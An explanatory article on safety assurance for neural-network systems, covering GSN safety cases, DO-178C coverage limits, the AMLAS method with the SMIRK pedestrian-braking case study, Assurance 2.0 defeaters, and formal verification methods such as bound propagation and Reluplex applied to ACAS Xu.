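# Assurance cases and continuous formal verification for safety-critical systems with neural networks

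## What is an assurance case, and why do neural networks complicate certification?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated context. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The method comes from work on safety-critical systems, which are systems whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and infusion pumps. A hazard is a condition of such a system that can lead to harm, such as a pump being able to deliver a drug faster than its setting allows. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the regulations that apply to it.

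The claim is what the author of the case asserts. The evidence consists of tests, analyses or proofs, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The smallest possible case has one of each. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, gives the example claim "System X can tolerate single component failures". The evidence could be a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The argument would then be that every route to the hazard in this tree needs at least two components to fail, so no single failure can produce it.

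Even a case this small leaves room for doubt. The tree may omit a failure, or two components may share a power supply, so that one fault disables both. The tree also covers only one of the hazards included in the claim. Engineers call a specific reason for doubt a defeater. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes assurance case arguments as generally inductive, meaning that they strongly suggest the claim is true but cannot guarantee it.

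Real cases are far larger. A real case splits the top claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until each one rests directly on evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw this structure. Claims appear as rectangles ("goals"), the reasoning that connects them as parallelograms ("strategies"), and references to evidence as circles ("solutions"). A separate context symbol gives the conditions under which a claim is supposed to hold. GSN forbids a strategy that leads straight to a solution, so a drawing of the example above would need a fourth node, a sub-goal such as "no single failure causes hazard H1". GSN lays out the reasoning so that other people can challenge it, but SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument.

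Safety cases began in British industry, mostly after accidents. Nuclear operators started writing them for reactor designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and 1965 legislation made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK then fell by more than 75% within a decade, but there is no comparison group for this figure. The early safety cases were long narratives. Explicit arguments were introduced after British engineers considered an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system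 in the late 1970s and found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. GSN followed at the University of York in the early 1990s.

### From requirement to tested code

Civil aviation took a different approach. The American rule that governs systems on transport aircraft is less than a page long and does not mention software. It requires that more severe failures be less likely, and that no single failure have catastrophic consequences. For software, the authorities accept compliance with a separate industry document, DO-178C (2011), as a way to satisfy the rule.

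DO-178C grades software by the harm its failure could cause. The grade, called the design assurance level (DAL), runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Engineers use the term IDAL for the level of a single software or hardware item. Software at a higher level must meet more objectives, and someone outside the development team must check more of them. Rushby counts 71 objectives for the most critical software. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 at level A and 28 at level D.

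These objectives centre on a chain from a sentence in English to executable code. Suppose a system requirement reads, "Warn the crew when the aircraft sinks more than 200 feet below the selected altitude, unless the landing gear is down." Engineers refine it into a low-level requirement precise enough to program from: set the alert if selected altitude minus measured altitude exceeds 200 feet and the gear is up. A programmer turns that into a single "if" statement with two conditions. The team records trace links in both directions, so a reviewer can start from the requirement and find its code and tests, or start from any line of code and find the requirement it implements.

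The tests come from the requirements, not the code, so they may not exercise everything the programmer wrote. Structural coverage analysis checks whether they do. Statement coverage measures whether every statement ran during the tests. Decision coverage measures whether each decision came out true at least once and false at least once. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also measures whether the tests have shown that each condition changes the outcome by itself. Three tests achieve it for the altitude warning: too low with the gear up (alert), too low with the gear down (no alert), and on altitude with the gear up (no alert).

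The uncovered code matters more than the coverage percentage. If no requirements-based test reaches a piece of code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the programmer has added code that no requirement calls for. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), structural coverage analysis at level A either shows that the tests are adequate or provides the data needed to refine them.

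The approach has a good record. Writing in 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airplane incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. He also concedes that nobody really knows why the practices work. DO-178C lists the evidence to produce but does not explain why that evidence is enough. This did little harm while new software resembled old software. With a new technology, a developer who cannot meet an objective cannot easily tell what assurance is lost, because the standard does not state the reason for the objective. DO-178C permits alternative methods if the applicant supplies a rationale, and it lists an assurance case as one way to present it.

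### What training produces

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products together with one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

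A whole layer therefore computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases. The output h becomes the input of the next layer. A deep network has several such layers, and a network that processes camera images can have millions of weights.

Programmers write the arithmetic, but a training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's error on a large set of examples. Developers can then freeze the weights and install the network, or let it keep learning in service. Aviation work so far concentrates on networks with frozen weights.

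A small neural network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two units, one that computes ReLU(x) and another that computes ReLU(−x). For x = 3 the sum is 3 + 0, and for x = −4 it is 0 + 4. Anyone can say what each weight in this network is for, but nobody can do that for a runway detector.

### Where the chain breaks

Neural networks first complicate certification at the requirements stage. A team can write "detect the runway in the camera image", but it cannot refine that requirement into rules about pixels, which is largely why it uses a network and trains it on examples. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work in the helicopter and avionics industry, write that the intended behaviour "emerges implicitly from training" rather than from "shall" statements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*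 (2026) quotes CoDANN II, a report on design assurance for neural networks, as similarly calling the link from requirements to implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

A frozen network is generally deterministic, because the same input run through the same arithmetic gives the same output. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* treats the output itself as non-deterministic, which would defeat any test that relies on repeating a result. Bezzecchi and colleagues are right to insist that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The step from examples to behaviour on new inputs is statistical, so repeating a test on one image reveals little about how the network will handle the next.

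In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) conclude that neural networks cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C, because it is practically impossible to map the values of trained weights to particular functions of the network. DO-178C has a provision for parameter files, such as configuration tables, that could let developers treat the weights as data, but it requires them to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a short table, but for a large network it amounts to the original problem of verifying the network's behaviour.

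One workaround is to treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirement in the software process. Writing code from it is then easy, because the network already consists of sums and products. The difficulty is in the review, where someone would have to confirm that a huge table of numbers is accurate, consistent and traceable to the requirement above it. But at level D the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so this check isn't required, and Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network of low criticality is certifiable under the existing text. This seems a fair reading of the standard. The obstacle therefore begins at level C, where those objectives start to apply.

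Structural coverage fails in a more misleading way, because a network can reach 100% coverage and still be wrong. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, and Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier finding that one randomly picked input did so. The absolute-value network shows why. Suppose training gives the second unit a weight of 0.5 in the sum instead of 1. For x = 3, the network correctly returns 3, and every multiplication and addition runs. If the programmer wrote ReLU as an "if" statement, the first unit takes one branch and the second unit takes the other, so even MC/DC is complete. Yet for x = −4, the network returns 2 instead of 4.

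The same faulty function can be written as ordinary code with a branch that returns x if x is at least zero and a second branch that returns −0.5x otherwise. The test with x = 3 runs only the first branch. The coverage report shows that the second was not run, and adding a test that runs it exposes the fault. In conventional software, different behaviour tends to be in different parts of the code, so coverage shows which parts are still untested. In a neural network, all behaviour passes through the same few loops, and the difference between a good network and a bad one is in the weights, which code coverage does not measure.

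DO-178C and its companion for whole aircraft systems, ARP4754A, also assume that a project passes through documented phases with a gate after each, whereas machine-learning teams train, look at the errors, collect more data and train again. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) calls this mismatch a recurring challenge across aviation uses of AI, and cites a literature review which found that no single method is sufficient across all criticality levels. Formal verification (mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a precise specification), runtime monitors and constraints on the system's architecture each meet some of the certification objectives. If the evidence has to come from several partial methods, someone must explain why it is sufficient when combined, and an assurance case is a natural place to do that.

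### The conditions of use

Examples now specify much of what requirements used to specify, so it matters where they come from. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to operate. For a runway detector, it might specify daylight, a minimum visibility, a range of distances and approach angles, and paved runways with standard markings. The ODD guides the collection of training and test data. It also limits the claim, so in a GSN diagram it would appear in a context node attached to the top goal. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

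An ODD is hard to write down. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the learned component inside it, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes the lack of further guidance on how to define either. Testing may not reveal an omission. If the ODD doesn't list wet runways that reflect the sun, the data may contain none, and the test results will look fine even if the component would fail on such runways.

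### Assurance that has to last

An ODD describes the world as developers expect it to be, but both the world and the system change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses "continuous assurance" for the effort to keep the argument and evidence valid through these changes, and divides it into three phases. Design-time assurance covers the evidence and reasoning that developers assemble before deployment. Runtime assurance checks whether the system still meets its safety requirements while it operates. For example, a monitor might detect that visibility has dropped below the limit in the ODD, so the conditions of the original claim no longer hold. Evolution-time assurance is the work engineers must do to preserve or restore the case after a change to the deployed system, such as a software update or an added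 feature. The three phases are more a proposal than an established practice. Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the first, for an illustrative robot that inspects a nuclear store.

Learned components make the last phase harder because their changes are difficult to trace to requirements. When engineers correct a conventional program, they usually edit a few lines, and the trace links list the requirements and tests that those lines affect. Correcting a network usually means retraining it, which can change every weight even if only a few hundred images are added, and retraining does not produce a list of affected requirements. A network can also need new evidence when its weights stay the same. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis when the hardware or software that runs the network changes, and the earlier certification does not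 carry over automatically.

Any such system raises two questions, and one can have a good answer while the other has a poor one. The first is what tests, proofs and argument can establish about the system with its current weights, software and ODD. The second is how much of that remains true after engineers retrain the system or update the software around it, or after the aircraft flies to an airport nobody considered when collecting the data.

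## How is an assurance case built for a learned component?

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method that the University of York developed for arguing that a trained network is safe. Each of its six stages has its own argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks that the developer fills in for a particular system. AMLAS is mainly for networks trained in advance on labelled examples. It covers only the learned component and takes the hazard analysis of the whole system as an input.

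### The six stages of AMLAS

The first step is scoping, in which engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, before they consider networks or accuracy. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be that the component identifies pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The claim is that the component meets these requirements in its intended environment, and supporting documents describe the system, its environment and the component's role. A second sensor or a human supervisor can reduce what the component has to achieve, although a supervisor may come to trust the machine too much. The pattern includes an explicit assumption that the allocated requirements are correct. If the hazard analysis missed a hazard, the car can still be dangerous even if every later stage succeeds.

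In the second stage, engineers translate the requirements into terms that apply to a model's output. "Identify the pedestrian" might become a requirement that the box the network draws around a person be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The developer claims that the translated requirements preserve the intent of the originals and that the model satisfies them. Expert review or simulation supports the claim about intent. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people want from the component and what the requirements state. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 or as 70 lowers an accuracy score equally, but only the second error is likely to cause a crash.

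The claim about data is that they are sufficient to develop and test a model that meets the requirements. Developers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, check the data against this specification, and record how they collected and altered the data. They keep separate sets for training, for their own tests and for verification, and the people who build the model never see the verification set. Completeness is the hardest of these properties to achieve. For a road-sign reader, 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction already make 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues concede that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, so the developer has to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. Poor balance can also undermine the claim, as in their example of a model that the AI company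 DeepMind built to detect kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

For the learning stage, the developers claim that they built the model appropriately, and support this with internal test results and a log of their reasons for choosing the model, settings and tools. A model that has fitted the noise in its training data will do badly on new images, and the internal tests won't reveal this if test images have leaked into training.

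In verification, independent people repeat the examination on the hidden data. Each safety requirement needs at least one test or formal proof. Developers who have seen the verification data can fix the particular images that fail without fixing the general weakness. A proof is also inadequate if the property it establishes doesn't represent the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues note that a guarantee against pixel changes below 0.06 on one image gives a user little information about performance in rain. The pattern also needs support for the claims that the test platform resembles the real one and that the mathematical model in a proof behaves like the trained network, but the guidance doesn't develop either claim.

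At deployment, the developer claims that the component still meets its safety requirements inside the complete system and will continue to do so in use. Engineers run the integrated system through realistic scenarios, predict the component's errors and design a response to each. For example, pedestrians don't vanish, so if the component detects one and then misses them for a few images, the car can ignore the gap. Engineers also install monitors to check that assumptions, such as daylight, still hold. An unrealistic simulator would undermine the scenario results, and an assumption that fails undetected would undermine the claim about continued use. Hawkins and colleagues write that a complete case also needs evidence from operation, but refer the reader elsewhere for how to provide it.

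### SMIRK, from hazard to test result

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and published the code, the data and the argument. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. When a simulated radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses and reconstructs that part of the image. A large reconstruction error suggests the object is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK does not brake.

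The team's hazard analysis found two hazards: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). A miss is more severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it. The top safety requirement covers both hazards, because SMIRK must start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team assigned the "if" to the pedestrian detector. For the "only if", it required the component to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, which the anomaly detector handles. This requirement already differs in meaning from the "only if", because an object that isn't a pedestrian may resemble the training data, and a real pedestrian may not.

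The ODD is deliberately narrow. It consists of single-lane asphalt roads through green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrian must be upright, which excludes a person lying on the road.

Within this ODD, the detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. False detections within 80 metres must not exceed 0.1% per image. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. It must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images per second. The 93% figure comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked it in a feasibility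 study and in system tests, but did not derive it from a tolerable rate of collisions.

The simulator offers eight pedestrian figures, and the team assigned each to only one data set. The network trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The verification set contained a different woman, a child and a male construction worker, as well as cubes and pyramids that SMIRK should ignore. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the verification tests on 208,884 images.

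| Measure | Limit used in the test | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres. The detector alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector corrected this but also caused more pedestrians to be missed. Some of the false detections were of real pedestrians, because the test counts a detection as false if the network's box overlaps too little with the true one. A child in a badly drawn box therefore counts as an error, even though braking would be right. Children and pyramids each accounted for roughly half of the detector's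 false detections.

The team then tested the whole system. Six variables, such as the pedestrian's speed and distance, gave 2,430 combinations, and the team chose 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and prevented 23 collisions. In the worst of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost full speed. SMIRK never braked for a cube, cone, sphere or pyramid in the 13 scenarios with objects. It also passed when the team repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes.

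Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this evidence. They have not analysed how the case would carry over to a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the network has seen very little other than pedestrians. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The case also does not cover deliberate attacks or interaction with other driver-assistance systems.

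### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Assurance arguments are usually inductive, so a reader can accept all the evidence and still doubt the claim. To expose such doubts, Robin Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for mostly deductive arguments, in which the claim must be true if everything below it is true. The writer of the case must therefore state whatever each step assumes. In SMIRK, the step from "the component meets each numerical requirement" to "the component recognises pedestrians well enough for safe braking" needs an extra claim, that the numerical requirements are together sufficient for safety in this ODD. Assurance 2.0 calls this a side-claim, and it needs its own support. The writer must also explain what a test result means, not merely attach the report.

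The indefeasibility criterion determines when to stop. Roughly, a belief is justified when the people examining it have answered every defeater they could find and know of no credible information that would overturn it. A defeater can rebut a claim by giving a reason to think it is false, or undercut it by showing that the evidence doesn't support it. To counter confirmation bias, reviewers also build a countercase for the opposite claim. The finished case records the defeaters and the replies. Bloomfield and Rushby do not reduce the result to a single confidence score, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

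SMIRK's published numbers contain a defeater that Borg and colleagues do not discuss when reporting the results. They claim that the component meets the requirement on five-image sequences. The requirement as written allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test used a limit of 3%, and the result was 2.3%. The looser limit undercuts the inference from passing the test to meeting the requirement, and the result rebuts the claim. Removing the anomaly detector lowers the figure to 0.13%, but false detections are then twice their limit. On the verification data, neither version of the component meets every requirement as written.

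The team might reply that 3% was the intended limit, but it would then have to show that 3% is safe. For ordinary misses it probably could. SMIRK starts looking for a pedestrian almost 80 metres before a collision, and at 70 km/h the car travels only about four metres in the time it takes to record two images. Missing two images before finding the pedestrian therefore uses up little of the available distance. But once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show, so the car doesn't brake at all if the rejection was wrong.

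The figure rose because the anomaly detector wrongly rejected real pedestrians. Adding it produced 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involve the construction worker. The three types of pedestrian in the verification set appear in nearly equal numbers of images, so SMIRK misses the worker in roughly 8.5% of his images within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit, although the average of 3.2% is well below it, and another requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians regardless of appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK missed only 0.81% of them at this distance. The detector probably rejects the worker so often because his clothes look unlike anything in the training data.

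However, SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all eight system tests that included him. But if each test is one independent check with an 8.5% chance of rejection, SMIRK would pass all eight about half the time, so these tests can't settle the matter. Resolving it properly would require a better anomaly detector, or at least a rule that lets later images overturn a rejection, followed by a new round of verification. That round would need new pedestrians, because the developers have learned what to fix from the old verification set and have already used all eight figures in the simulator's catalogue.

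*Understanding* (2026), which compares Assurance 2.0 with the philosopher Catherine Elgin's theory of knowledge, finds that the method needs a more explicit way to represent "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but useful. SMIRK's simulator contains many of them, including the identical radar signatures. A reviewer needs to know which of these the safety claim depends on, and a list of assumptions may not show this.

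### Systems that follow instructions

SMIRK's developers could list everything that was supposed to vary in its input, but that is harder for a car that takes spoken or written instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, which drives in a simulator using a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The model takes in camera images and text, and produces driving actions and a written explanation. The text input creates a new hazard, because a passenger can tell the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it.

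Yu and colleagues found that ordinary hazard analysis is not enough, because it lists only what can go wrong, and a car that refused every instruction would be useless. They therefore added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. They used the analysis to make two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation, such as changing lanes or stopping at an intersection, because the same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

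This structure is sensible, but so far there is little evidence to put into it. Yu and colleagues do not report how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction, and they leave ambiguous and adversarial wording to future work. Nobody can count the sentences a passenger might say in the way that SMIRK's team counted 2,430 combinations. In Yu and colleagues' procedure for completing the case, the analyst searches the system's documents for evidence that supports each remaining claim, but never has to look for an instruction that the car handles badly. This invites the confirmation bias that Assurance 2.0 is meant to prevent.

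### Abilities that developers discover after training

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, consider more general AI systems, including ones that generate text or carry out tasks by themselves. Developers train these systems on a broad objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what they can do. This is a problem for AMLAS from the scoping stage onwards, because engineers cannot allocate safety requirements for an ability that nobody knows about. Lee and colleagues argue that testing must help define the scope of the case. If testers discover a new ability, the developer may have to add claims about it.

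Their scheme includes claims that a model cannot do some particular harmful thing, a type of claim with no counterpart in SMIRK. Tests give only weak support for such claims, because a model may fail a task only because the testers asked in the wrong way. Lee and colleagues note that some unexpected behaviour appears only in tests that resemble real deployment.

There may also be no correct answer to test against. SMIRK's simulator records the pedestrian's position down to the pixel, but Lee and colleagues' case study is a government system that evaluates tenders, and competent people can disagree about which bid is best. In such cases developers often argue that the new system is no worse than the people or software already doing the job. That argument is only as good as the baseline, which in many cases nobody has formally certified. The comparison can also go out of date, because many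 applications depend on another company's language model, which that company may change without notice.

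## What does formal verification of a neural network prove?

Tests like those of SMIRK's pedestrian detector each cover one image. Formal verification aims to prove a property for every input in a region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't run the network on each one and has to analyze the network's arithmetic instead.

The problem has three parts: a network N, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The task is to prove that

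N(x) is in Y for every x in X,

or to find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Engineers have to derive X and Y from a written requirement, which is a hard problem of its own.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. An incomplete verifier may stop and report "unknown". Soundness matters more for a safety case because an "unknown" leaves a visible gap in the evidence, whereas an unsound verifier can report a false property as proved, and a reader of the case would not be able to distinguish that result from a valid proof.

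The most common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's decision. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every x′ with

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ.

The expression on the left is the largest change in any single number of the input. If x is an image, X contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than δ, though all the pixels may change at once. Y contains the outputs that give the original label, whether or not that label is correct.

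### A proof by hand

The absolute-value network described earlier is small enough to verify on paper. It computes h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), and outputs y = h1 + h2. Let X be the interval from −1 to 1 and the property be that y is at most 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, replaces each number in the network with a range and works forward through the layers. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives a y between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 2, both units would have to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The method cannot rule this out because it computes a separate range for each unit and does not record how the units depend on each other.

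Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x is at least 0, then h1 = x and h2 = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all of X, so they prove the property.

Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. If they don't, it picks a ReLU whose incoming value could be positive or negative, makes one subproblem for each case, and computes tighter bounds in both. It continues until it has proved every subproblem or found a counterexample in one of them. If the property were that y is at most 0.9, no bound could prove it for the case where x is at least 0, because the network reduces to y = x there. The verifier would soon find a counterexample such as x = 0.95.

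Better bounds reduce the need to split. Linear bound propagation encloses each unit between straight lines instead of between two constants. On this interval, the line (x + 1)/2 never falls below ReLU(x), and the line (1 − x)/2 never falls below ReLU(−x). Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

and the property follows without any split. The two x terms cancel, which captures the dependence that the interval method lost.

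Linear bounds can also be too loose. The function g = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) rises with x and then stays at 0.5. To bound it from above, a verifier needs a line above the first unit and a line below the second, and on the same interval the best pair of lines proves only that g is at most 0.75. Splitting on the sign of x tightens this bound to 0.5. If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so g is 0. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs exactly x and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, so g is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The verifier doesn't need to split on the second unit, because a linear bound on it is enough once the first is exact.

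### Solver encodings and the cost of splitting

Engineers can also use a general-purpose satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic statements. For the absolute-value network, the list contains the range of x, the equation y = h1 + h2 and the negated property, y > 1. It also contains an either-or statement for each ReLU. If z is the value that enters the unit and h the value that leaves it, then either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. If no values satisfy the whole list, the result is "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), which means that there is no counterexample and the property holds.

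Mixed-integer programming replaces the either-or statement with a switch b that must be 0 or 1. M is a number larger than any value in the network:

h ≥ 0, h ≤ Mb, z ≤ Mb, −M(1 − b) ≤ z − h ≤ M(1 − b).

When b = 1, the last condition forces h = z. When b = 0, the others force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The solver can maximise y over all permitted values of x and the switches. For the absolute-value network, it finds a maximum of 1.

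According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), standard linear programming algorithms can easily handle everything in a network except the activation functions. These are difficult because each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A cleverer algorithm can avoid most of these combinations in many networks, but probably not in all. Katz and colleagues proved that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks, by showing how to turn a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, somebody has to set each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause on a list has at least one true entry among its three. A single ReLU can check a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3:

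c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

For each clause, c is 0 if all three entries are 0, and exactly 1 otherwise. The network adds up these values, so for n clauses the total reaches n only if every clause has a true entry. A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Up to a small tolerance, the property "the total is always below n" is then false exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. No known method can do that, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

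Trained networks are often easier to verify than this worst case. If the bounds show that the value entering a unit is positive throughout X, the unit passes it on unchanged, and the verifier never needs to split on that unit. Shrinking X settles more units this way, which is one reason so many published proofs concern tiny regions around single inputs.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The study that introduced Reluplex was the first to verify networks with hundreds of ReLUs for a realistic aviation task. The networks were built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so they trained the networks as a possible replacement for the table. The prototype's 45 networks needed less than 3 megabytes.

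Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

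Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It allows temporary mismatches between a ReLU's incoming and outgoing values and repairs them during the search. Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with the same equations as the absolute-value example, searching for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y of at least 0.5. All values start at 0. The algorithm raises y to 0.5 and balances this by raising h1 to 0.5. Now h1 doesn't match its incoming value, which is still 0, so the algorithm raises that to 0.5 too. This forces x to 0.5, every condition holds, and the search ends without a split. Reluplex splits on a unit only if five repairs have not resolved the mismatch.

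The team compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, none in more than 93 seconds. The best of the others solved three. The team then checked ten properties of the advisories:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
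| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst-scored advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying away: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
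| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

A counterexample proves that a network violates a property, but people must still decide which of the two to change. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault in the network, whose output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had already suggested this, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 led to a different conclusion. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, which meant that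 the property was wrong.

Property 3 covers less of collision avoidance than it appears to, because its X contains only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they are less than a second from collision, and a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees per second. Useful advice has to come earlier, yet none of the ten properties requires a turn when fast aircraft approach head-on from further away. This is a minor criticism of a study that set out to demonstrate an algorithm, but it would be a serious defeater in a safety case that cited property 3 as evidence that the system avoids head-on collisions.

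Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary input points of one network. At one point, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.01 in six seconds but took four hours for δ = 0.1. At another, it proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05, so the robust margin differs between points. They also defined global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within δ of each other produce similar outputs. Proving this is harder because it requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search can't be confined to a small region. They were able to prove global robustness only for small networks.

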